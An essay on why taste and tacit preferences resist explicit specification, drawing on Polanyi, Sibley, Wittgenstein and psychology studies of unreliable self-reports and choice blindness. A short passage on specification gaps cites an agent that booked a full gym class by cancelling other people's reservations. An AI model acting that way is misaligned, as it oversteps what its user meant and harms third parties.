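# Preferences people cannot put into words: why taste resists specification, and how repeated human judgement corrects AI output

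## Taste, tacit preference and the task of telling an AI what you want

Taste is the ability to tell better from worse in work whose quality no fixed test can settle, such as a paragraph of fiction, a poster or a page layout. People with taste often cannot explain their judgements. A preference is tacit when a person's choices show it but the person cannot fully state it. Tacit preferences matter for artificial intelligence because people direct AI systems largely through specifications, which are explicit statements of what they want, such as prompts, rules, scoring formulas or lists of criteria. A specification omits any part of a preference that people did not manage to put into it.

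The word "taste" has recently become fashionable. Nguyen (2026), in *Why We Like Things*, describes it as the technology industry's catch-all term for whatever work AI leaves to people, and complains that those who use the word often fail to explain what taste is.

Suppose someone asks an AI model for the first paragraph of a ghost story set in a rented house, with a narrator who lives alone and no gore. The first draft has a storm and a creaking stair. The second opens on a letter from a dead aunt. In the third, the narrator announces that he does not believe in ghosts. In the fourth, a neighbour's child waves at an upstairs window, and the fifth describes a cold patch in the hall. All five are competent and meet the request, but she rejects them. In the sixth, the narrator comes home, finds the kettle warm, and goes on complaining about the rent. She accepts it at once. When a friend asks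 what changed, she says that the sixth is more understated, but the fourth was understated too. Humour might explain her choice, but the third was funnier. She is sure of her choice but cannot explain it in a way that would have helped her write a better prompt.

### What the word "taste" covers

Perhaps she simply liked the sixth draft, and liking needs no explanation. Immanuel Kant distinguished such liking from taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) explains the distinction with his example of Canary wine, a case of what he called the agreeable. If one drinker enjoys the wine and another does not, neither is mistaken. A judgement that something is beautiful also rests on a feeling of pleasure, but the person making it claims that it is correct and that the opposite judgement is wrong. On this view, somebody who gets nothing from Shakespeare's sonnets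 is in error. Cooks and wine merchants are experts in what most palates will enjoy, but the majority doesn't set a standard of correctness in either case, since a person with an odd palate commits no fault and most people can be wrong about beauty.

Some experimental philosophers have asked people whether such judgements aim at correctness, and take the answers as evidence that they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that questionnaire answers are a poor guide to how people judge, and that professed sceptics still treat some music as better than other music. That seems right as a description of the practice. Whether the practice is justified is a separate question, and Kant's answer to it has little support.

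This second sense, discernment that a person claims is correct, is taste proper, and it predates Kant. In 1712, Joseph Addison used the word for the faculty of telling faults from perfections in writing. He held that people are born with this faculty but have to cultivate it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Taste*.

"Taste" can also mean the shared standards of a field. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, under which a domain is creative when a field of people (editors, juries, voters) decides what a work is worth, rather than a predetermined criterion. Programming is creative by this definition, since people decide which code to merge. The psychologist Teresa Amabile built the consensual assessment technique on a similar idea,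 using the independent judgements of people who know the domain as the measure. *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark for AI-made visual design, cites her technique as a precedent.

The essay *Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste* compares a field's standards, in one of its hostile analogies, to a code of ritual purity. Trained priests agree on the code and apply it consistently to foods their ancestors never saw, while uneducated believers keep getting it wrong. If taste is like that, agreement among experts may show only that they were trained the same way, which leaves open how much respect their standards deserve.

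The kettle draft could be the better one in any of these senses. The woman may simply enjoy grumbling narrators, she may be right that it is the better paragraph, or years of reading may have given her the standards of people who edit ghost stories. Her conviction may feel the same in each case, but the difference matters a great deal for an AI system. Only she can provide evidence of what she likes. If she claims that the paragraph is better, she can be wrong, and a field's standards are recorded in thousands of acceptances and rejections.

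### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, described predicaments like hers when he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. Polanyi (1966) argues for this in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* with examples of ordinary skills. We can pick out a known face among a million others but usually cannot say how, and most cyclists would be wrong if they tried to explain how they stay upright.

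He explains that we attend *from* many clues *to* the whole they make up. The cyclist attends to the ride and is aware of the small muscular corrections only as part of it, perhaps too faintly to identify them. Attending to the clues themselves can spoil the performance, as when a pianist concentrates on his fingers and seizes up. On his account, the woman attends from the words, the rhythm and the order of events to an impression of the paragraph, and she judges that impression.

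Polanyi also had an experiment to point to. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, yet on questioning they could not identify them. (Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for years and by 1960, in Polanyi's telling, had confirmed it.)

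Finding the rule and stating it does not always help. A cyclist who tips by an angle α must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. The formula is well known, but nobody learns to ride by memorising it. Polanyi concluded that people always need tacit knowledge to use explicit knowledge.

Polanyi's examples of tacit knowledge mix several reasons why people leave what they know unsaid. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but someone is keeping it secret or the expert doesn't realise that the novice needs telling. Much of what scientists had to learn from one another to build a new type of laser was of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, as in cycling, and science can in principle spell it out. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber,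 2013) explains that Collins locates the third kind, collective tacit knowledge, in society, whose members' brains connect with one another rather as neurons do within a single brain. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people accept. Collins thinks nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that some genius may prove him wrong tomorrow.

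So the complaint that a preference "cannot be stated" has three meanings, and they call for different remedies.

- **Not yet stated.** The woman may want a house in Britain and never have thought to mention it. A good question would bring that out.
- **Not statable by this person.** An experienced editor might read the six drafts and remark that only in the sixth does the narrator fail to notice what is wrong. If that is the difference, a statement exists and she needed someone else to find it.
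- **Not statable at all.** The editor's remark might fit these six drafts and fail on the next twenty, and so might every replacement for it. Collins expects this where the standard lives in a group. The philosopher Frank Sibley argued for something similar on logical grounds, that no list of features ever suffices for an aesthetic verdict.

These correspond only loosely to Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. Introspection is a poor way to tell them apart because, as Collins observes, all tacit knowledge feels the same to the person who encounters it, and the kinds mostly occur together.

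Even in the hardest case, where nobody can put what they know into words, others may still learn it. Polanyi's medical students learn to read chest X-rays through weeks of practice, without a definition of what they are looking for. Spangher and colleagues point out that language models must have absorbed some tacit knowledge to handle ordinary language, but they leave open whether current training methods can capture every form of it.

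### How a preference reaches an AI system

The generator is the AI model that produces the outputs, which here are drafts. People can convey a preference to it by stating what they want, giving examples, or judging its outputs.

Statements take the least effort. The ghost-story prompt is one, and so is a rubric, a written list of criteria against which a person or a model scores an output. A statement can mention taste without conveying any. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt for grading stories written by another model in training. The prompt requires logical coherence and a strong technical foundation, sets a scale of 0 to 100 on which even a difference of one or two points should be meaningful, and credits the grader with "clear and well-developed taste", but does not describe what that taste favours. Wu, Zeng and colleagues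 (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, go further and define taste as telling good from bad under an explicit rubric. Yet their cues for judging images are composition, hierarchy, restraint and technical finish, and a judge who could not already recognise restraint would get little help from the word.

Wording like this works to the extent that the model has learned the standard elsewhere, and it may well have learned a good deal. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that language models already incorporate judgements of taste, from literary criticism to people's ratings of model responses.

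Examples can show an AI what someone wants without a description. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 trained writers and several AI models imitated passages by 50 acclaimed authors, and expert judges compared the results without knowing which were which. At first the models worked from the same brief as the writers: a summary of the content, twenty excerpts and a written description of the author's style. The experts preferred the human version in 82.7% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned a model by continuing its training on each author's complete works, after which the experts preferred the AI version in 62% of cases.

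The first brief contained both statements and examples, so the study did not cleanly compare the two. The second stage also covered only 30 of the authors and one model, GPT-4o, and all the passages were short. But the instruction in the fine-tuning data described the style only by the author's name. The second stage gave the model more text, on average 583 times as much as the first.

Judging outputs is easier for people than either. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training models from human feedback, Lambert notes that choosing the better of two answers is far easier than writing the better one, and that developers turn to such preferences where no right answer exists. His example is a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. This kind of judgement, which records only which of two outputs is better, is called a pairwise comparison. The ghost-story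 customer did something similar, judging by overall impression with no stated criteria.

People's judgements can shape a generator's output in two ways. In a selection loop, a person chooses from a batch of outputs, the next batch depends on that choice, and the cycle repeats. Alternatively, a developer collects many judgements and uses them to train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts, as a single number, how highly people would rate an output. The developer then adjusts the generator so that its outputs score higher. Nobody has to explain why they preferred one draft to another. The drawback, as Lambert stresses, is that the single number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste with the influence of the judge's culture and the design of the comparison screen.

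### What goes unstated has no protection

A system optimises the objective it has, which may differ from the one its users had in mind. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, where the objective depends on only *k* of them, will often set the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

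A toy calculation shows why. Let *d* be the dread in a paragraph and *r* its restraint, and suppose they compete for room, so that *d* + *r* = 1. A reader who wants both, and whose satisfaction is *d* × *r*, does best with half of each. A system that scores paragraphs on *d* alone will settle on *d* = 1 and *r* = 0, where her satisfaction is zero. This happens even though the score doesn't penalise restraint, because any restraint leaves less room for dread.

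Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates this with a parable. A man in a wheelchair has a device that brings about any outcome he specifies, by some physically possible path. His mother is in a burning building, and he specifies that she should get further from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. If he adds a clause against explosions, she falls from a window instead. Each new clause records another of his judgements, and there is always another to add. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to correct a common misreading. His point was that a great deal has to be built into whatever the machine pursues, not that a machine could never understand or predict human values. The same applies to taste. A model that could predict the woman's choice of the kettle draft might still write about cold patches in hallways if its training had rewarded that.

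Milder versions occur with today's agents, AI models that carry out tasks with real accounts and tools. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Schneier and Raghavan mention one that booked its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant.

Models often meet requirements that a prompt leaves out, but not reliably. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 plausible requirements for three everyday tasks, including travel advice, and tested models on prompts that omitted half of each task's requirements. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an omitted requirement more than 98% of the time, and stronger models did so more often. On average, however, omitting a requirement cut compliance by 22.6%. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one,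 5.9% of omitted requirements lost more than a fifth of their compliance, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because performance fell by up to 19% as the list grew.

Somebody could write down and check all 60 of those requirements, so they belong with the preferences that are merely not yet stated. The parable is similar in that anyone can say what the wish lacked once the building has exploded. The ghost-story customer is worse off, because she can't tell from the failed drafts what her prompt is missing. She has five drafts she does not want and one she does, and so far all she can add to her prompt is which one she wants.

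## Why no list of features settles a judgement of taste

The ghost-story customer could next list what the sixth draft has and the others lack: an everyday object, a complaint, a narrator who fails to notice what is wrong. Psychologists have found that people's explanations of their choices are often unreliable, but suppose hers are honest and accurate. She could lengthen the list by comparing more drafts, but the philosopher Frank Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) that no list, however long, could guarantee that a word like "understated" applies to every paragraph that meets it.

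### Square, intelligent, delicate

Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that a novel has many characters or that a painting is mostly blue, but it takes taste to tell that a poem is tightly knit or that a picture lacks balance. Sibley calls words like "tightly knit" and "balanced" aesthetic terms. To find out how plain features like blueness relate to these terms, he compares "delicate" with words that work differently.

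"Square" has necessary and sufficient conditions. A figure with four equal sides and four right angles is a square, and nothing else is.

The conditions for calling someone "intelligent" are looser. No single ability is necessary and the list of relevant abilities has no end, but each ability can only count in favour. Being good at chess can be a reason to call someone intelligent, but never a reason to call him unintelligent. If he has enough of these abilities, nobody who understands the word can deny that it applies. Legal terms such as "contract" are looser in another way, because fraud or duress can void an agreement. But anyone who knows that there was an offer, an acceptance and nothing to void the agreement knows that there is a contract.

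Sibley claims that "delicate" has no sufficient conditions, even of these loose kinds. We can't conclude that a vase must be delicate because it is pale pink, somewhat curving and lightly mottled, and adding more features to the description wouldn't change that.

Plain features such as slimness, lightness and pale colour do count towards delicacy, and it would be odd to call something delicate because of its bright, intense colouring. But Sibley says they count only "characteristically", because almost the same features go with "insipid", "anaemic" and "washed out". Someone could describe an object at length using only features that suit delicacy, and the object might still turn out to be insipid on inspection. Novices' work often fails in this way. A failed and a successful painting in the manner of Degas may have more plain features in common than either has with a good Fragonard.

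Other features do not even count consistently for or against a work. Regular metre and rhyme make one poem powerful and another monotonous, and a critic would say that each poem has its effect "because of" the metre, not "in spite of" it.

The metre example shows only that metre alone cannot predict a poem's quality. If regular metre strengthens poems on violent subjects and deadens poems on placid ones, a rule that mentions both metre and subject would predict perfectly. Sibley needs, and makes, the stronger claim that no such additions could ever complete the rule. He denies that the trouble is a shortage of words or extreme complexity. Even if we named every shade and curve, or used samples instead of names, he thinks we still could not state the conditions for an aesthetic quality, because it depends on the exact combination of colours and shapes, and a slight change might destroy it.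 His examples support this well as an account of how people use aesthetic words, but they do not prove it for every rule that anyone could write.

Sibley also allows that plain features can rule an aesthetic term out. If someone hears that a painting contains nothing but a couple of faint blue and grey bars against a light fawn background, he can be sure without seeing it that it isn't garish, but he would have to look to know whether it is serene or insipid. The words "nothing but" matter, since a painting can be mostly pale and still garish. Similarly, a prompt that bans gore, screams and exclamation marks will keep out many lurid paragraphs but let dull ones through.

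### What critics are doing when they give reasons

Critics talk a lot about a work's features, even though features never settle a judgement of taste. *The Concept of the Aesthetic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out an explanation that Arnold Isenberg offered ten years before Sibley's paper. A critic praises a painting for the wavelike contour of the figures in its foreground. Nobody believes the principle she seems to rely on, that paintings with such a contour are better for it. Isenberg concluded that her remark gives directions for perceiving. It leads the viewer to group the figures in a certain way, so that he sees for himself what she saw.

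Sibley lists the techniques critics use to help someone see a quality in a work. They point to a patch of colour, or name the quality itself. They ask how much weaker the picture would be if a patch of yellow were lighter and further to the right. If one metaphor fails, they try another, and sometimes a sweep of the arm works better than talking.

Nearly all of these techniques need the work in front of both people. Someone writing a prompt before any draft exists has nothing to point at. "Keep it as flat as the line about the kettle" is useful advice to somebody who has the sixth draft to hand, but in the original prompt it would have led the model to write repeatedly about kettles.

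### Attempts to find general criteria

Monroe Beardsley, an American philosopher of art, thought that critics have exactly three general standards: unity, complexity and intensity. *Consistency, Conversational Implicatures and the Generality of Critical Reasons* (Jovanović, 2015) explains his view that an increase in any one of them always makes a work better, provided that the other two do not fall. If Beardsley is right, a rubric for any work of art needs only these three criteria.

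Sibley replied that the properties of a work interact, mostly in ways nobody can predict, so making a particular work more intense may make it worse. Beardsley's proviso does not obviously rule this out. Adding a scream to the last line of the kettle paragraph would make it more intense, perhaps with no loss of unity or complexity, but someone who admires the paragraph would still want the scream removed.

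Beardsley's three criteria are also difficult to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if intensity is always a merit, no law determines which plain features make a work intense. Beardsley's account leaves this claim of Sibley's intact, so a judge still needs taste to find the intensity. Sibley himself accepted general reasons of this limited kind. "It's good because it's comical" makes sense as it stands, in a way that "it's good because it's yellow" does not, although comedy can harm a particular work. So Beardsley is partly right, because critics can name general merits, and a list of them may help someone who can already recognise them to organise their thinking.

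Later philosophers tried weaker principles. Stephen Davies restricts each principle to one type of work, such as Hollywood Westerns or romantic symphonies, while John Bender's principles state only tendencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Davies has reduced the number of counterexamples but has not shown that none remain. Its objection to Bender is that critics do not speak in probabilities, and that a critic who called a film "almost certainly good" would sound as if she had not seen it. It adds that a critic could discover such principles only by observing works she had already judged good, so the principles can be no sounder than those judgements.

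That last objection goes too far. A critic may misjudge a film because she is tired, but a pattern drawn from two hundred of her judgements averages out such lapses, so it could well be a better guide than her next verdict. It cannot correct a mistake she makes in all two hundred. Bender's tendencies therefore look like the most defensible kind of written criterion, and researchers have begun to measure how far such criteria fall short of people's choices.

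Peter Kivy, a philosopher of music, attacked Sibley more directly. In the 1970s he argued that conditions do govern some aesthetic terms, such as "unified" when critics apply it to music. If a composer has derived every theme in a movement from a single motif, a listener who denies that the movement is unified in any way seems to have misunderstood the word.

Sibley had already conceded some cases of this kind. Other things being equal, the thinner a glass is, the more delicate it is. And someone told that a face has a single rheumy eye, a wart-covered nose and a twisted mouth may be entitled to call it hideous without seeing it. Sibley thought such cases marginal. Kivy's example suggests that they are less marginal, and that critics' words range from nearly rule-bound to not rule-bound at all. But "unified" is among the most structural aesthetic words, and even there it may take a trained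 ear to hear that one theme derives from another. The example therefore gives little reason to expect conditions for "delicate" or "understated".

Another objection is that Sibley's distinction is circular. He defines aesthetic terms as the words that require taste, and taste as the ability to notice what those words describe. Sackris and Larsen object in *Are there “aesthetic” judgments?* that this doesn't explain how "graceful" differs in kind from "affordable" or "tasty". Sibley defended the distinction by saying that people can recognise clear examples, just as they must recognise that some judgements concern morality before they can begin ethics. But the examples become dated. *The Myth of the Aesthetic* cites the philosopher Berys Gaut, who noted that a list made today should include "transgressive" and "resisting closure", whereas Sibley's favours the elegance and delicacy that critics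 of his time valued.

Sackris and Larsen's charge succeeds against the distinction as a definition. Lacking conditions for their use doesn't set aesthetic words apart either, since colour words also lack them. But the charge weakens the argument about "delicate" much less, because it includes no list of plain features that guarantees the word applies, whatever sort of word it is.

### Dependence without rules

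Sibley thought that a thing's aesthetic qualities depend on its plain ones. A thing is graceful because of its particular lines and movements, and it always makes sense to ask which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this implies that two things that differ in beauty must also differ in some other respect, and that nothing can become more or less beautiful unless something else about it changes. Philosophers call this relation supervenience.

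It has a simple mathematical form. Let *x* be a complete plain description of a work and *a*(*x*) its aesthetic quality. Supervenience says that

if *x* = *y*, then *a*(*x*) = *a*(*y*).

This is just what makes *a* a function, since each description goes with one quality. So a mapping from plain features to aesthetic qualities exists even if Sibley is right. What he and many other philosophers deny is that anyone can state it as a general rule and use that rule to predict the quality of new works. (There is always a useless rule, which is that a vase exactly like this delicate one in every respect will also be delicate.)

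The description may have to cover more than the object. The philosopher Kendall Walton imagined a category of works called "guernicas", which have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* on surfaces moulded like relief maps. People who saw Picasso's flat canvas as a guernica might find it cold and lifeless, whereas we find it violent. If Walton is right that the category matters, the mapping needs the category as well as the canvas, and should be written *a*(*x*, *c*), with *c* for the context. A mapping that predicts people's preferences also needs to include whose preferences they are, because the same paragraph can delight the ghost-story customer and bore her friend.

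A mapping from features to verdicts need not be learnable. If tiny changes to a vase flipped the verdict at random, no number of examples would help with the next vase. But verdicts can't be that erratic, because children learn words like "graceful" from examples and then apply them to things they have never seen. Sibley stresses that this learning depends on natural responses, such as a child's tendency to skip or march to music, or to notice roses before grass. A learner without those responses would presumably need many more examples.

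Sibley describes a man who has no taste and works out rules by shrewd observation to hide it. The man often says the right thing, but Sibley objects that he can never be confident, because a slight change in an object might ruin his calculations. Sibley also objects that the man only guesses, and has no more reason to choose tasteful objects for himself than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places.

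A man without taste who learns to predict verdicts from past cases has much in common with a reward model. That he only guesses is a reason not to credit him with taste, but it doesn't make his guesses less useful to people who have it. The objection that slight changes to an object can make his predictions fail is more serious for an AI developer, but the developer can test how often they fail and on what sort of object.

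A reward model that predicted well would not refute Sibley, even though it is a formula whose numbers anybody can print out. Sibley denied that examples yield principles that would guide people "consistently and intelligibly" in applying a word to new cases. Billions of printed numbers would not guide anyone intelligibly, and the customer could not learn from them why she preferred the kettle draft.

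### Applying a written rule

Even if somebody found the right list, people would still have to apply each item on it, and Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* that no written rule settles how to do that. In his example, a teacher trains a pupil to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. The examples he has seen fit his reading as well as the teacher's. The teacher could add a rule for interpreting "add 2", but the pupil might misread that too.

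Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in 1982. Take someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and define an operation called "quus" as follows:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, no fact about the person alone makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57, and 5 the wrong one, by the rule he has been following. Talk of a correct answer makes sense only within a community whose members agree in practice. Many philosophers reject this, both as a reading of Wittgenstein and as a solution. Wittgenstein himself says that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and that shows in what people do. Both sides can accept that the text of a rule does not produce agreement by itself, and that people who agree on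 how to follow "add 2" share some training. This should be even more true of an instruction like "show restraint".

Food inspectors, for example, can disagree about violations even when they apply the same health code. In a trial that began in 2014, the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the food programme for Seattle and King County, randomly assigned half of the county's inspectors to peer review. One day a week for 16 weeks, each of these inspectors visited restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague, and the two scored violations separately. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that the pairs cited major items differently in 60% of inspections, even when they had observed identical conditions and agreed about the risks.

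The code was detailed. The model that such codes draw on runs to nearly 800 pages, according to Ho. Ho also mentions two Seattle inspectors who saw Caesar dressing made with raw eggs in the same restaurant and disagreed about whether to cite it. Some wording in health codes is open to interpretation, such as the requirement for "adequate spacing" between foods. But inspectors also disagreed for other reasons. They differed over how large a risk was, and one admitted that they had only thought they knew the code.

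The inspectors in the programme met every week to go over the code and discuss how to use their discretion, and worked in teams through photographs from the field. The county wrote standards for the common items that inspectors scored inconsistently, and trained the inspectors on them. In *Does Peer Review Work?*, Ho (2017) compared the two groups across more than 28,000 inspections they carried out independently. Peer review raised the number of violations inspectors detected by 17% to 19%. It also appeared to reduce the differences between inspectors, largely because those who had been reluctant to cite violations began to cite more.

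Even so, substantial differences remained. The programme combined new written guidance with discussion of particular cases, so we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, though a health department can at least look to rates of illness for an independent check. People who score stories against a rubric have no such check, and their rubrics are usually much shorter than 800 pages. If two of them disagree about "restraint", a longer definition may help less than going through a dozen stories together.

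### Judging from a description

Sibley's argument suggests that nobody can safely judge a work from a description of its features. In *Art and Its Objects*, Richard Wollheim defended a broader claim, which he named the acquaintance principle. Under this principle, judgements of aesthetic value must be based on first-hand experience of the object, and one person cannot pass them on to another except within narrow limits.

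Sibley's claim does not imply that we cannot learn a work's aesthetic qualities from other people. If a friend with good taste says that a vase is delicate, she is giving her verdict, not a list of features, and we might have good reason to believe her. Aaron Meskin and others argue that people do gain aesthetic knowledge in this way. We choose films and holidays on other people's word, and if we are wary of such testimony, that may only be because so much of it is unreliable. Malcolm Budd distinguished learning from others that a work is good from appreciating it, which requires experiencing the work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows judgements of taste that rest on authority or on induction from past cases, but notes that these depend indirectly on judgements that somebody made from their own response.

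The objectors seem right about knowledge, which makes the acquaintance principle too strong as Wollheim stated it. A weaker version still holds, in which someone must have experienced the work, or at least enough works like it, before there is any verdict to pass on. A description in plain terms cannot replace that experience.

This matters whenever people judge a description of an AI system's output instead of the output itself, such as when they approve an outline or score a summary. Suppose the model had offered the ghost-story customer six one-line summaries. From these she could have rejected the storm and the cold patch in the hall. In the sixth, a man comes home, finds the kettle warm and grumbles about his rent, and that summary would fit a tedious paragraph as well as the one she accepted. If the model had also described the draft as "understated", she would have had its testimony,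 and the value of that would depend on how often she had read drafts the model called understated and agreed.

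## Why people give unreliable reasons for what they like

When the ghost-story customer says she chose the sixth draft because it was understated, she may be honest but wrong. She is claiming that the understatement caused her to like the draft. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested such claims, often by changing something that might influence people's choices and then asking them what influenced them.

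### Guessing at one's own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On their account, someone who explains why she likes a thing infers the cause from her general beliefs about what makes people like things, so she is right only when the real cause happens to be plausible.

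In two of their experiments, shoppers judged the quality of four nightgowns (378 people) or four pairs of nylon stockings (52 people). The stockings were identical, yet people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. (The researchers had not set out to study position at all. They were trying to influence people with the smell of the garments, which didn't work.)

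Another of their experiments is closer to the ghost story. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby while washing her. Students whose version left out a description of the baby's messy crib reported practically the same emotional impact as those who read it. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted much the same effect. This match supports the theory well, because the students who had read the description in the passage seem to have known no more about its effect than those who were guessing.

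The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Each shopper saw one arrangement once, and the effect of position shows up only across many shoppers, so no individual could have noticed it. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have looked from left to right and held off choosing the early pairs. If so, the last pair may have looked best when a shopper reached it, and a shopper who said so was right about the immediate cause. Critics also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the "processes" that people supposedly cannot report. When critics reanalysed a related experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, they found clear signs that people had some access to these processes.

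Nisbett and Wilson themselves conceded that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the experiments could not show that people are never accurate about their reasons. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson accepted in 2002 that the original claims went too far. The narrower claim, that people may sincerely and confidently cite a feature that made no difference to their choice, still stands.

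### When giving reasons changes the preference

A mistaken explanation would do little harm if it left the preference unchanged. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) tested whether explaining a preference changes it, using 49 college students and five strawberry jams. The jams came from a *Consumer Reports* ranking of 45 brands by trained tasters. JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, gives their ranks as 1, 11, 24, 32 and 44. After tasting all five, half the students wrote why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. Then everyone rated the jams.

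The ratings of students who had not analysed their reasons had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with only 0.11 for students who had, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing reasons draws attention to features that are easy to name and sound like good reasons, such as chunkiness or tartness, and that people then give those features more weight than when they simply taste.

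In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks raise some doubts about the jam study. Most students tasted all the jams before giving reasons for any of them, so their memories of the tastes may have blurred. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to prove much. The students' ratings also closely matched their written reasons, perhaps because they wanted to appear consistent.

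The experts are a questionable standard too, since a student who likes the 44th-ranked jam isn't wrong about what he likes. Wilson and his colleagues accepted this objection and ran a study in which people later judged their own choices, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993). The researchers showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, two of them captioned photographs of cats. About half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. Each student then rated the posters and, unobserved, picked one to take home.

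| | Wrote about something else | Wrote down reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Monet or the Van Gogh | 20 of 21 (95%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Satisfaction about three weeks later (0 = average) | +0.26 | −0.26 |

The satisfaction score combines answers to five questions asked by telephone, including whether the student had hung the poster and how much money she would want for it. The scores of students who gave reasons and those who did not differed by about half a standard deviation. When they chose, the students who gave reasons liked their posters at least as much as the others did.

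The students' written reasons suggest how this happened. They gave about twice as many reasons to like the humorous posters as to dislike them, while their reasons about the paintings were more evenly balanced. It is easier to say what is good about a joke than about a Monet. The attitude implied by a student's reasons correlated 0.93 with the ratings she then gave. Wilson and colleagues think the reasons faded from memory once the poster was at home, and the students went back to their usual way of looking at pictures.

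The effect was strongest among students who had taken few art courses. The ratings of those who had taken more didn't clearly change, perhaps because their reasons about the paintings were more consistent. But these comparisons involve very few people. Only eight students in the reasons group chose a humorous poster, too few to show that they in particular caused the drop in satisfaction.

McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons also made people worse at judging how well others would like advertisements, but better at estimating the lengths of rivers. This fits Wilson's explanation, since people can state the considerations that help them estimate a river's length. Wilson and colleagues similarly argue that people are unlikely to talk themselves into the wrong can opener, because the reasons for liking one are few and obvious.

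The jam and poster studies suggest only that having to produce reasons can distort a judgement, and even this evidence comes largely from small samples. They do not show that people choose better without thinking. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made that stronger claim, and reported that 60% of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after solving anagrams, against 25% after deliberating. But Newell and Shanks describe a later experiment with almost 400 participants in which about 60% chose the best option whether they deliberated, answered at once or did a puzzle first, so judging by feel has no advantage over deliberation.

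### Explaining choices that people did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group's reasons were wrong, but not that any particular person's were. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to show this for individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

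People noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who later claimed to have noticed. In the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Some named features that only the rejected face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others mentioned features that only their original choice had. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed, emotional and confident as those of real choices. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

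The same laboratory repeated the trick in a supermarket in Lund. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) had 180 shoppers taste two jams and smell two teas, and say which of each pair they preferred. The jars had a lid at both ends and a different product in each half, so an experimenter could turn a jar over and serve shoppers the product they had just rejected. Shoppers detected about a third of the swaps, even counting vague remarks that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. They missed more than half of the swaps between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam.

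The shoppers said the samples were easy to tell apart (7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea), and those who missed a swap were as confident in their choice as those whose samples had not been swapped. Half the participants knew they would take home the product they chose. They were no better at detecting swaps, and with tea they detected fewer. Hall and colleagues conclude that a choice does not simply reveal an underlying preference, as economists often assume.

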